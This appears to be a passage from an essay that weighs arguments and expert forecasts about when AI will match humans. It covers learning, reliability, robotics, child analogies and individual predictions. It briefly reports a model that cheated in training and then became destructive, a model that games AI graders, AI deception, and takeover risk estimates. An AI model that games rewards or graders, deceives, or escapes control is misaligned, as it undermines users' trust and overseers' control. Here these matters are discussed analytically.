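However, a result can be good evidence without being proof. Suppose an observer starts by giving a 50% probability that a model's method is general. If a general method would pass an unfamiliar test 90% of the time and a narrow one 10%, a pass raises the probability that the method is general to 90%. If the model had trained on thousands of similar tests, a narrow method might pass 80% of the time, and the same result would raise the probability only to about 53%. The argument therefore depends on how unfamiliar the test was. The private games were meant to be unlike anything public, but outsiders can't check what Astra was trained on.

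Roitblat complains more broadly that people choose how to represent a problem and how to judge a solution, leaving the machine only to adjust numbers. But Astra's play is hard to explain as looking up labels. ARC Prize's replays show it inventing a compact notation for each game's objects, rules and unfinished plans. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote a route-finder for a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote a program to compare its predictions with what happened.

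Roitblat also claims that current models can't solve "insight" problems whose answers nobody has published. His example of an insight problem is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners of a chessboard are removed. Trying every arrangement would take too long, but each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so the answer is no. Astra has since solved two of Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 unsolved mathematics problems, so Roitblat's claim was too strong unless both could be solved without insight.

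His argument is stronger for problems that have no agreed test of success, such as whether to protect Venice with flood barriers or by raising the city. A benchmark with an answer key can't measure how well a machine handles those.

### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that the main obstacle was that models can't improve at a job the way an employee does. He compared the situation to teaching the saxophone by letting a student make one attempt, sending her away, and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. No one would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, made a similar complaint that October, saying that you can't just tell a model something and expect it to remember.

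Everyday use doesn't change a model's weights, which explains the zeros for memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' test. Developers could keep training a model on each customer's work, but new training tends to damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. They would also have to store different weights for each customer and prevent anyone from teaching the model something false. Having the model save notes instead is cheaper and safer, but summaries leave things out, and some skills are hard to put into words.

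The ARC-AGI-3 results show that a good record is enough for learning within a session, at least in a small world. This narrows the gap, but the gap remains for learning that takes months, such as when a new employee learns which clients need careful handling and which of the boss's instructions to take literally.

### Reliability

Marcus has argued for years that neural networks learn statistical patterns instead of storing facts and rules explicitly, so they can fail without warning when a case differs from their training data. He wants hybrid systems that combine neural networks with the explicit symbols used in ordinary computer programs.

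Small error rates matter because jobs have many steps. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices a mistake, it completes 200 steps without an error only 13% of the time. At 99.9% per step, this rises to 82%. Karpathy, drawing on his work on self-driving cars, calls this improvement a "march of nines" and thinks each extra nine takes about as much work as the one before. The calculation is too pessimistic about models and people that check their work.

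Reliability is still a problem in late 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the new Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of analysing real spreadsheets and reports. If its mistakes were random and every question equally hard, it would answer about 91% correctly on a single attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.625). It could also be getting the same questions wrong every time. An employer could deal with random mistakes by running the model several times and comparing the answers, but repetition wouldn't help with questions it always gets wrong.

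A model can also fail by misunderstanding the request. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra 6.2 solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. He also finds it good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user needs. This is one blogger's judgement, though he says most feedback on the model has been negative.

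The hybrid approach Marcus recommends is already partly in use. When Astra writes a program to solve a maze, it uses explicit symbols, and Marcus has cited similar tool use in earlier models as support for his view. Companies are already building such hybrids, so if hybrids are the answer, the case for a long delay is weaker. The reliability gap has narrowed but is still wide enough to matter at work.

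### A model of the physical world

LeCun objects that a network can learn only so much from text, because people rarely write down what everybody knows, such as that a pushed glass slides before it falls. A person can imagine the push and roughly predict what would follow. LeCun calls this ability to predict the results of actions a world model. He thinks planning depends on it, because a planner has to compare possible actions before trying one.

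Training on video doesn't automatically solve this. A network that has to predict every pixel of the next frame wastes capacity on unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture, turns each scene into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, so the network can ignore the leaves and still track a passing car. He left Meta to develop this approach at his own company.

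Astra's play counts against the strongest version of his argument. Astra worked out how the games behaved, recorded this as logical rules, and used the rules to plan, which amounts to having a world model in the relevant sense. But the games take place on a flat grid of 16 colours, and nothing moves until the player does. A wet glass has weight and friction, and it can move before anyone acts. The gap has therefore closed for simple artificial worlds but not for physical ones.

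### Moravec's paradox and the state of robots

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has been refining sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless although they are very complicated. Abstract reasoning is recent and feels hard because we aren't especially good at it.

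A shortage of data makes physical tasks even harder for current methods to learn. The internet holds an immense amount of writing but hardly any record of, for example, how hard a hand presses on a wet plate.

A test from November 2026 shows how uneven the results are. Artificial Analysis had nine leading language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*). Each model wrote code to direct the robot while a separate program kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for themselves, like the notes in Patel's saxophone lesson. Artificial Analysis then tested them in rooms with new layouts and lighting.

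All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, completing 61 of its 100 attempts, including all of those at playing a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. Grasping was the main difficulty. In every successful attempt at putting a box on a shelf, the robot squeezed the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it. In a separate trial, seven of the nine models broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

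The test doesn't show the limit of robotics, because these models had to write code for a robot body, which most of their training had nothing to do with. Other developers train networks directly on recordings of robots at work, and in 2024 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated one that folded laundry. Progress is also quick. GPT-6 Astra scored 46 out of 100, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released about eleven weeks later, scored 71.

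Some of the remaining weakness comes from the controls. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which Robocurve had Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright, a task a person would do in a few seconds. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. With software that let it adjust speeds and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10, with a median of 4 minutes, and the AI cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13.

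Robots have largely learned to move around a room, but handling objects well enough to be useful remains an open problem. That delays high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL), which include physical work, but not AGI defined by mental work alone.

### Data, chips and electricity

Even if present methods are sound in principle, they could run short of training text. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of usable public text. They projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing as they had been.

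Companies can get around a shortage of text by having models generate their own practice material, as the ARC Prize Foundation believes they did with its puzzles. Like reinforcement learning, this works best where a computer can check the answers, so the shortage would hold models back more in nursing or negotiation than in mathematics or programming. That would tend to make their abilities even more uneven.

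The supply of chips is slow to expand, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, and a new factory takes years to build. Electricity has similar delays, because a data centre needs power stations and transmission lines. Suppose that the computing used in the largest training run grows fourfold each year, while chips do 40% more work per unit of electricity each year. If the runs don't get longer, the power they need grows by a factor of 4/1.4, or almost three, each year. A run that draws 100 megawatts today would need nearly 7,000 megawatts four years later, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors.

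Growth like that can't go on for long. In another study from 2024, Epoch AI considered power, chips, data and communication delays together and concluded that by 2030 developers could probably carry out a training run with about 10,000 times the computing of GPT-4's. On that estimate, physical limits would start to constrain growth around the end of the decade.

Limits on electricity and chips would also affect forecasts. Sarma and colleagues regard trends in computing as one of the few inputs with predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware. A forecaster who extends those trends beyond the point where there is enough electricity to sustain them will give dates that are too early. Better software could partly offset these limits. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, so even if the supply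 of chips stopped growing, companies could still get more out of the ones they have.

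## Comparing AI to a toddler or an adolescent

People often sum up what present models lack by giving AI an age. The oldest comparison of this kind was part of Alan Turing's plan for building a computer that could pass what we now call the Turing test. Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty people could write the program in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". That seemed slow, so he suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with very little mechanism and many blank sheets, so that the program could be short.

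Part of the education would use rewards and punishments, but Turing saw that these signals carry very little information. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, and was hit for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. The teacher therefore also needs a way to convey more information, such as language. Today's developers similarly use text to supply most of the information and reinforcement learning to add the rewards.

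Turing expected that it would take more than one attempt to build a good child machine. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again, a process he compared to evolution. He also expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, as today's engineers are.

He used the comparison to choose a method and never claimed that an existing machine had reached a child's level. Later writers mostly use it to describe the AI of their own time.

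### Whose adolescence?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, the adolescent is humanity, although the title sounds as if it describes AI. Amodei takes the phrase from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. He argues that humanity is about to gain enormous power and may be too immature to handle it. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* interprets the essay the same way and compares humanity to a teenager with the keys to a supercar.

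Other readers have applied the idea of adolescence to AI itself. Banyan Hill's *AI Is Growing Up And We Need To Guide It*, from an investment newsletter, describes AI's "awkward adolescent phase". A blog post, 21st Century Tech's *AIs Need To Learn Like Toddlers And Not Skip The Steps*, interprets Amodei as saying that AI is reaching adolescence, but argues that it is still a toddler, mainly because AI companies skipped the early steps of learning. A toddler learns what a dog is by seeing, hearing and smelling a few dogs, while a model learns from a huge collection of text and pictures.

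The same post also criticises current AIs for "adolescent behaviours" such as deception, and points out that AIs "don't grow up", which means they aren't in a toddler phase either. So neither "toddler" nor "adolescent" is a measurement, and the dispute between the two words comes from a misreading of Amodei.

### From preschool to PhD

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, turned the comparison into a scale in "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of his book-length essay *Situational Awareness*. The chapter compares GPT-2 (2019), which could barely count to five, to a preschooler; GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil; and GPT-4 (2023), which beat most high-school students on their own exams, to a smart high-school student.

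Aschenbrenner attributes much of this progress to "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with efficiency gains from better algorithms. He expected it to grow about 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4. By 2027, that would bring a second jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler, and quite possibly AGI.

It is hard to know what a second jump of that size would mean on this scale. A preschooler is about 4 and a high-school student about 17, so the first jump covers 13 years of growing up. Another 13 years leads to a 30-year-old. But 30-year-olds aren't nearly as far ahead of 17-year-olds as 17-year-olds are ahead of 4-year-olds, because people's abilities level off. Taken literally, then, the scale suggests that AI will level off too, which is the opposite of Aschenbrenner's conclusion. His forecast really depends on the trend in effective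 compute, and it would be just as strong or weak if he had never mentioned school. (He does call the comparison "difficult and flawed".)

Altman used a different scale at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'* reports that he said GPT-3 felt like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 like a college student and GPT-5 like a PhD-level expert. He and Aschenbrenner placed GPT-3 several school years apart. Altman was also selling GPT-5. The model had no lasting memory, so unlike a human expert, it couldn't recall the previous day's work without notes.

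Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objects to ranking people and models on a single scale. A typical high-school student can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but you can trust her not to invent court cases for a legal brief or recommend thickening pizza sauce with glue. Models have since passed some of the tests Kannegieter cites, such as the early ARC puzzles, but his objection still holds because even a greatly improved model can have strengths and weaknesses that no student has.

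### Hinton's three-year-olds and tiger cub

Hinton makes people, rather than AI, the children. Fox Business' *'Godfather of AI' warns machines could soon outthink humans* reports that he asked a conference in Las Vegas to imagine being in charge of a playground of three-year-olds while also working for them. The smarter party could easily get around the other, and he expects AI to be the smarter one. His remedy is to give AI something like maternal instincts: "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants." The comparison describes life once AI is much more intelligent than people, but it assumes this will happen and is not evidence for it.

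Hinton has compared AI to a cute tiger cub, saying that you should worry unless you can be very sure it won't want to kill you when it grows up (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). In the same interview, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% to 20%, but called this a "wild guess".

Comparing AI to a tiger cub is a good warning against judging a growing thing by how harmless it is today. But we worry about tiger cubs because we have seen adult tigers. We know how big they get, how they behave and how long they take to grow, and we know none of this about AI.

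### Four claims in one comparison

Someone who compares AI to a child may mean that it is immature, that it will keep growing, that it will pass through known stages in order, or that it needs an upbringing. Any of these could be true without the others.

AI is certainly unfinished, but calling it a toddler misleadingly suggests that it lacks the abilities toddlers lack. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in Popular Science's *We should build a baby-brained artificial intelligence* (2018), rejects the idea that children are "starter adults". She considers them better at learning than adults and more inventive in many ways. They can extract a general principle from a tiny amount of information. A language model has read more than any adult but needs vast numbers of examples to learn, so its strengths and weaknesses are nearly the reverse of a toddler's.

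A child also keeps growing without anyone deciding that she should, but a released model does not grow into its successor. OpenAI made GPT-4 by training another network with much more computing power than it used for GPT-3. The series of models improves only as long as companies keep adding to it. Turing's comparison with evolution fits this better than the comparison with a growing child. Amodei expects rapid improvement to continue, but he bases this on a decade of steadily rising test results and admits that the trend could end.

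Models have gained abilities in a very different order from children. According to 21st Century Tech, children say their first words at 12 to 18 months, start joining nouns to verbs before they are two, and read by about five. GPT-4 could write before it could see or hear, and models solved research-level mathematics problems while they could still hardly load a dishwasher. This shows that models don't need to go through the early stages of child development to reach the later ones.

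Doctors can tell parents roughly when their baby will walk because many other babies have already learned to. No earlier AI has gone through the full course of development, so there is no comparable timetable for AI.

The claim that AI needs an upbringing has more evidence behind it. Amodei thinks that training a model is more like growing something than building it. Anthropic trains Claude on a document of values, which he compares to a letter from a dead parent, sealed until the child reaches adulthood. He also describes an experiment in which Claude was told not to cheat but was trained in environments where it could. Claude cheated, then became destructive in other ways. Amodei thinks this happened because it had decided it was a "bad person".

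Many parents would recognise that worry, but they probably wouldn't respond to it as Anthropic did. The company changed the instructions to ask Claude to cheat whenever it could, on the grounds that this would help the company understand its training environments. Amodei reports that this solved the problem.

A mistake in training also affects every copy of a model, whereas parents raise one child at a time. Amodei worries that companies with similar methods could all make the same mistake. None of this depends on AI being young, since a superintelligent system would need good values even more than today's models do.

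### One model at several ages

Psychologists once expressed a child's test result as a mental age, the age at which an average child gets the same score. A six-year-old who did as well as a typical eight-year-old had a mental age of eight. A single age is a reasonable summary if a person's abilities tend to rise together, as children's roughly do.

We can try this with GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has tested it against children of every age, so the ages here are guesses, but moving them by a few years wouldn't change the result.

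- In mathematics, Astra solves problems that would take a specialist days. Call that age 30, although most 30-year-olds couldn't begin to do it.
- In spatial reasoning with real objects, it took about four minutes to stand three bottles upright with robot arms, even with improved controls. A three-year-old would probably be faster.
- In learning from experience, its weights keep nothing from one day's work to the next. A one-year-old who has learned a word still knows it next week.

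Averaging the ages 30, 3 and 1 gives about 11, which is far from the level of any of the abilities averaged. An 11-year-old can't do research-level mathematics, but can stand up a bottle and remember what they learned last month.

Dividing the abilities more finely doesn't make the comparison with a child's age work. Astra was slow with real bottles but beat the median human on nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3's flat games, so its "spatial reasoning" alone has at least two ages. Its learning does too, because Astra learned those games quickly within a session. People can therefore describe the same model accurately by its lowest age to belittle it or by its highest to sell it.

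### Machines that learn as children do

Some researchers take the comparison literally and try to build AI that develops like a child. In this field, developmental robotics, a machine starts with a few built-in abilities, explores its surroundings, learns from people and uses each new skill to acquire the next. Stefik and Price (2023), in *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, think this approach may have more potential than the mainstream ones. They report that projects have typically stopped before reaching what they call the Toddler Barrier, the level of a child of about two who doesn't yet speak fluently.

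Their example shows why the barrier is so high. A toddler is stacking blocks when his father walks up to a closet with his arms full of presents. The boy gets up and opens the door. To do the same, a robot would have to see, grasp and stack blocks, and then work out that the man wants to put the presents away, that he needs both hands to hold them, and that he will fail without help. These researchers would consider a robot with a toddler's abilities a great achievement, although bloggers call AI a toddler to belittle it.

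At the later Reading Barrier, a machine would have to use written sources skilfully and skeptically. Language models start with written text, without a child's years of play and conversation, and Stefik and Price compare them to "pedantic children who have book knowledge but lack real experience".

A typical neural network learns to recognise cats from perhaps 50,000 photographs. Gopnik's research suggests that engineers might copy children by building a system that forms a theory of what a cat is from one picture and revises it as more cats appear, much as a scientist would. She thinks children learn in both ways at once. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) maintains that AI still lacks some of children's abilities.

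Computer scientist Christopher Kanan focuses on how skills build on each other. Infants learn basic muscle control before they walk, and walk before they attempt gymnastics. In the University of Rochester's *How artificial general intelligence could learn like a human*, he says that language models don't learn cumulatively in this way and aren't properly tested for it. His laboratory is trying to change that. If it succeeds, the work would help close one of the largest gaps in present models. A machine could also match people without learning this way, just as models reached advanced mathematics without developing as children do.

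Child psychology can help researchers study AI even if AI is nothing like a child. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute calls AI an "alien intelligence" in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She proposes studying it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals, who also can't explain their thinking. In the early 1900s, a horse seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioners. A careful experimenter would check whether an AI model similarly relies on unintended cues.

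### Why the comparisons give no date

Hinton's playground analogy illustrates how little control people might have over something much smarter than they are, and Amodei's adolescence analogy illustrates how power can come before good judgement. Both help explain why someone is worried, but they don't help predict when AI will match or exceed humans at every task.

A developmental comparison can give a date for AGI only if we specify AI's present age, the age that counts as AGI and how fast AI matures. If AI was 2 in late 2026, AGI is 18 and AI matures as fast as a child, AGI would arrive in 2042. On Aschenbrenner's scale, models gained 13 years of development in four years, and at that speed AGI would arrive in 2031. If AI was instead 15 in late 2026, AGI would arrive in 2029 at a child's speed or 2027 at Aschenbrenner's.

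All four dates depend on numbers that can't come from facts about children. A forecaster has to get the speed from measurements of AI and replace "18" with a definition of AGI. With both of those, the forecaster no longer needs the comparison to a child.

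## Predictions by individual researchers and company heads

AI researchers have predicted dates for human-level machines since the 1950s, and the most famous early dates have passed. Turing expected that by about 2000 a computer would fool the average judge 30% of the time after five minutes of typed conversation. No program clearly did this until the 2020s.

Herbert Simon, an economist who helped to found the field, wrote in 1965 that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a ...". That includes physical work, so Simon was in effect predicting full automation of labour by 1985. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will substantially be solved". This prediction is harder to judge because "generation" and "substantially" are vague. But thirty years later computers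 still couldn't hold a conversation, although one could beat Kasparov at chess.

Simon and Minsky were more optimistic than most of their colleagues. In 1973 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 63 experts in AI or related fields. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* reports that only 17 of them expected AI at the level of an adult human within 20 years, and 26 thought it would take more than 50. Published forecasts come from people who chose to make them, and the best-remembered forecasts tend to be the boldest.

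### Ninety-five predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) looked for patterns in a larger set of predictions. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for it. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI. He took the midpoint of any range, rounded down, so "between 2020 and 2045" would become 2032. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, Armstrong used that year. If a forecaster predicted only superintelligence or only partial AI, Armstrong used the date unchanged.

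He and Sotala then counted the years from each prediction to the date it gave. Of 62 predictions they labelled "expert", 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 "non-expert" ones (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 forecasters gave a date within five years of their own expected death.

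About two thirds of the dates in the study fell outside the 16-to-25-year range, and experts' predictions often differed by 50 years. People therefore exaggerate when they sum up the study, as they often do, as showing that AI is always 20 years away.

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each person reached their prediction, in which 62 entries said "expert authority". An expert who cited a model or an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction. (Even without the mistake, the study couldn't have shown who was more accurate, because most of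 the dates were still in the future.)

Armstrong sorted the predictions again by profession. The share falling 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for people working specifically on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. So some clustering remains, mostly among people who may have gone into AGI research because they expected it to succeed soon. AI Impacts calls the evidence for a cluster around 20 years weak and finds little sign that a bias causes it. It does think public statements give earlier dates than surveys, though by less than a decade.

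Another pattern in the data seems more worrying to me than the cluster would be to most readers of it.

Predictions made before and after 2000 put AI about equally far in the future, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. For example, if forecasters in 1990 and 2010 both say "30 years", the expected date moves from 2020 to 2040.

The record is still not as bad as its reputation. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version of the data, the median forecaster expects AGI to become more likely than not between 2033 and 2037. That is close to Alexander's median of 2034, and the prediction hasn't failed yet.

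Armstrong and Sotala also explain why expertise may not help much here. Experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. AGI has never arrived, so nobody has had that practice. The two also say that people are fairly good at predicting work that needs only effort and money, but bad at predicting new ideas. A forecaster who expects present methods to be enough therefore has an easier job than one waiting for a breakthrough, if present methods are in fact enough.

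### Hinton's dates

Hinton has given at least five different dates, and they are not all for the same milestone. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away". Within days he wrote on Twitter, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence." He added that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people.

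In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in early 2024, Geoffrey Hinton gave a 50% probability that AI would "get smarter than us" within 20 years, and said it would probably be much smarter within a hundred. He repeated the first figure that June, in BNN Bloomberg's *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*. The Romanes figure is, if anything, a longer forecast than 5 to 20 years, because someone who gives that range presumably has a median inside it, while a 50% chance within 20 years puts the median at 20. The headline of Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years* presents the figure as a shorter forecast.

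The dates he gave in 2026 are earlier, but some of them are for narrower achievements. In May he predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade and that it would have something like Einstein's ability within about 20 years, Lichtenberg reports. He forecast that AI would be more intelligent than people in three to ten years. In November he said that this "might happen within 10 years".

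None of these forecasts mentions physical work, so none gives a date for machines matching people at every task. They are also hard to score, because "5 to 20 years" can't be proved too early until May 2043, and no outcome can prove a single 50-50 forecast wrong.

### Christiano's 18 months

Hinton made his November remark after Paul Christiano lectured in Toronto. Hinton said he had been warning that AI would get smarter than people and that "it might happen within 10 years", so he was the one scaring others. Then he heard Christiano say that "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", which he called terrifying (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

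The ten-year forecast is Hinton's and the 18-month forecast is Christiano's, but some outlets mixed them up. The headline of Linda Ikeji's Blog's *AI could wipe out humans in the next three years* (2026) attributes that warning to the "godfather of AI", although the article itself correctly attributes the three-year figure to Christiano. Myle (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings*, describes Hinton as preparing to tell government leaders about a risk within roughly three years. Hinton did say he would pass on Christiano's concerns, and he finds the prospect terrifying, which suggests he thinks it possible, but he didn't adopt Christiano's date.

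In October, Christiano told reporters there was "a real chance", over "something like a six-to-18-month horizon", of AI that people couldn't defeat if it tried to escape their control (BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*). He wasn't giving a date for AGI. In September, he had put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three (Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026).

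By November he was calling the three-year risk "high", though he said that any number was a subjective opinion. His even odds of a takeover assumed that companies would go at top speed, which he didn't expect. He had also raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating, from 50% two months earlier to about two thirds, partly because of AI's improvement on a test built from freelance jobs that take people around ten hours. The share of these jobs that AI did acceptably had risen from under 2% to about 40% in a year.

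Christiano made one forecast about AI doing everything. He said that if progress since 2018 is any guide, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). That would be 2030, and the forecast is as broad as Simon's. Christiano qualified it with "if" and "could", so it would be unfair to report it as what he expects to happen.

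### The radiologists

In his best-known failed prediction, Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would do better than they did within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Critics often attribute a stronger claim to him. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), for example, says he predicted that radiology would no longer be a profession. But even the advice he actually gave was bad. Ten years later there is still a shortage of radiologists, as The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* notes, and hospitals that had followed his advice would be worse off.

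In June 2026 Hinton called the prediction "way early" and gave two reasons for the mistake. First, AI made it cheaper to read a scan, so hospitals ordered more scans. (If each scan takes half as long to read and doctors order twice as many, a hospital needs just as many radiologists as before.) Second, he hadn't known what radiologists do. He had based his idea of their work on a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a job only interpreting scans.

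Cantrill (2026) argues in *Fool's Expertise* that the second mistake is typical: Hinton knows about neural networks but makes claims far outside that field. This is a good objection to his forecasts about jobs, but a weaker one to a forecast that AI will become more intelligent than people, which is much closer to his subject. The objection is also strong against a forecast that AI will match or exceed humans at every task, because that forecast is about the tasks as well as the machines, and nobody is an expert on every job.

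Jensen Huang went further in September 2026, telling the podcaster Ezra Klein that all of Hinton's predictions "have been wrong" and adding, "Enough predictions." He was mainly disputing Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe, which he said was "not grounded on science". Scribner (2026) points out in *Enough predictions* that Hinton had admitted as much a month earlier.

Hinton answered in an October interview with the *Guardian* that he was warning of a serious possibility, not predicting the event. He said nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*). He argued on CNN that nobody can calculate the risk from a technology that has never existed before, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026).

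Huang judges the record too harshly. Hinton was wrong about radiologists, but the dates he forecast for AI overtaking people haven't arrived yet. He was also right, for decades and against most of his colleagues, that neural networks would work, and Nvidia has earned a fortune from their success. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* reports Huang's own prediction that there is a 0% chance of AI destroying the world by 2030. That prediction needs at least as much scientific support as Hinton's 10%.

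### Company heads and sceptics

The forecasts below come mostly from the forecasters' own essays, posts and interviews.

| Forecaster | Date | Prediction | By when | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | August 2023 | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | 2025 or 2026 | Roughly met |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields | Possibly 2027 or early 2028, possibly much later | Not due |
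| Sam Altman | September 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days", perhaps longer | Not due |
| Sam Altman | June 2025 | AI that can work out new insights | 2026 | Met, at least in mathematics |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2026 | AGI, with a 50% chance | 2030 | Not due |
| Shane Legg | 2009 | Human-level AI | 2028, as an average | Not due |
| Shane Legg | December 2025 | "Minimal AGI", with a 50% chance | 2028 | Not due |
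| Elon Musk | July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | Mid-2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Elon Musk | January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2026 or 2027 | Not due |
| Gary Marcus | January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | End of 2025 | Correct on most definitions |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI about a decade away | About 2035 | Not due |

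Musk has the worst record of these forecasters. In 2020 he predicted that AI would match or exceed humans in less than five years, in 2024 he predicted it by the following year, and in 2026 he predicted it within a year or two. The first two misses are a good reason to give the third forecast very little weight, though they don't prove it will fail.

Legg's forecast has been the steadiest. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records that he predicted 2028 in 2009 and stood by it in 2012. Almost everyone else's date has moved since then. He might still be wrong, and a forecaster who never changes his mind may be ignoring the evidence. But events since 2009 have moved other people's forecasts towards his, as one would expect if he was right.

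Amodei and Altman each have one forecast that came true, but both were for a specific ability and were easier to meet than a forecast of AGI. Altman's "new insights" forecast is also easy to meet, since solving two of Adamczewski and Bloom's open problems is enough. His forecast of superintelligence is vaguer, since 2,000 days from September 2024 ends in March 2030 and 3,000 days ends in December 2032.

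Marcus was right about 2025, but someone who predicts every year that AGI won't arrive will be wrong only once. His prediction deserves credit mainly because Musk was publicly saying the opposite. His 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" gave no date, and it has aged badly given how far test scores have risen since. He has also made a riskier forecast by betting the policy researcher Miles Brundage that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks. One of the tasks is writing a book of Pulitzer quality.

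Karpathy's forecast implies AGI by the mid-2030s, which is sceptical only by the standards of his industry. Soon after the interview in which he made it, he wrote on X that his dates were five to ten times more pessimistic than those he heard at parties in San Francisco. LeCun gives a less definite estimate of "years, if not decades".

### Reasons to discount or credit a forecaster

Company heads who need to raise billions benefit if investors think that AGI is near. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* reports that the investor Michael Burry suspects AI leaders of talking up their models' power in order to raise valuations before their companies go public. Hinton makes a similar complaint about Huang, who "wants to sell more chips" and so has a reason to play down the dangers.

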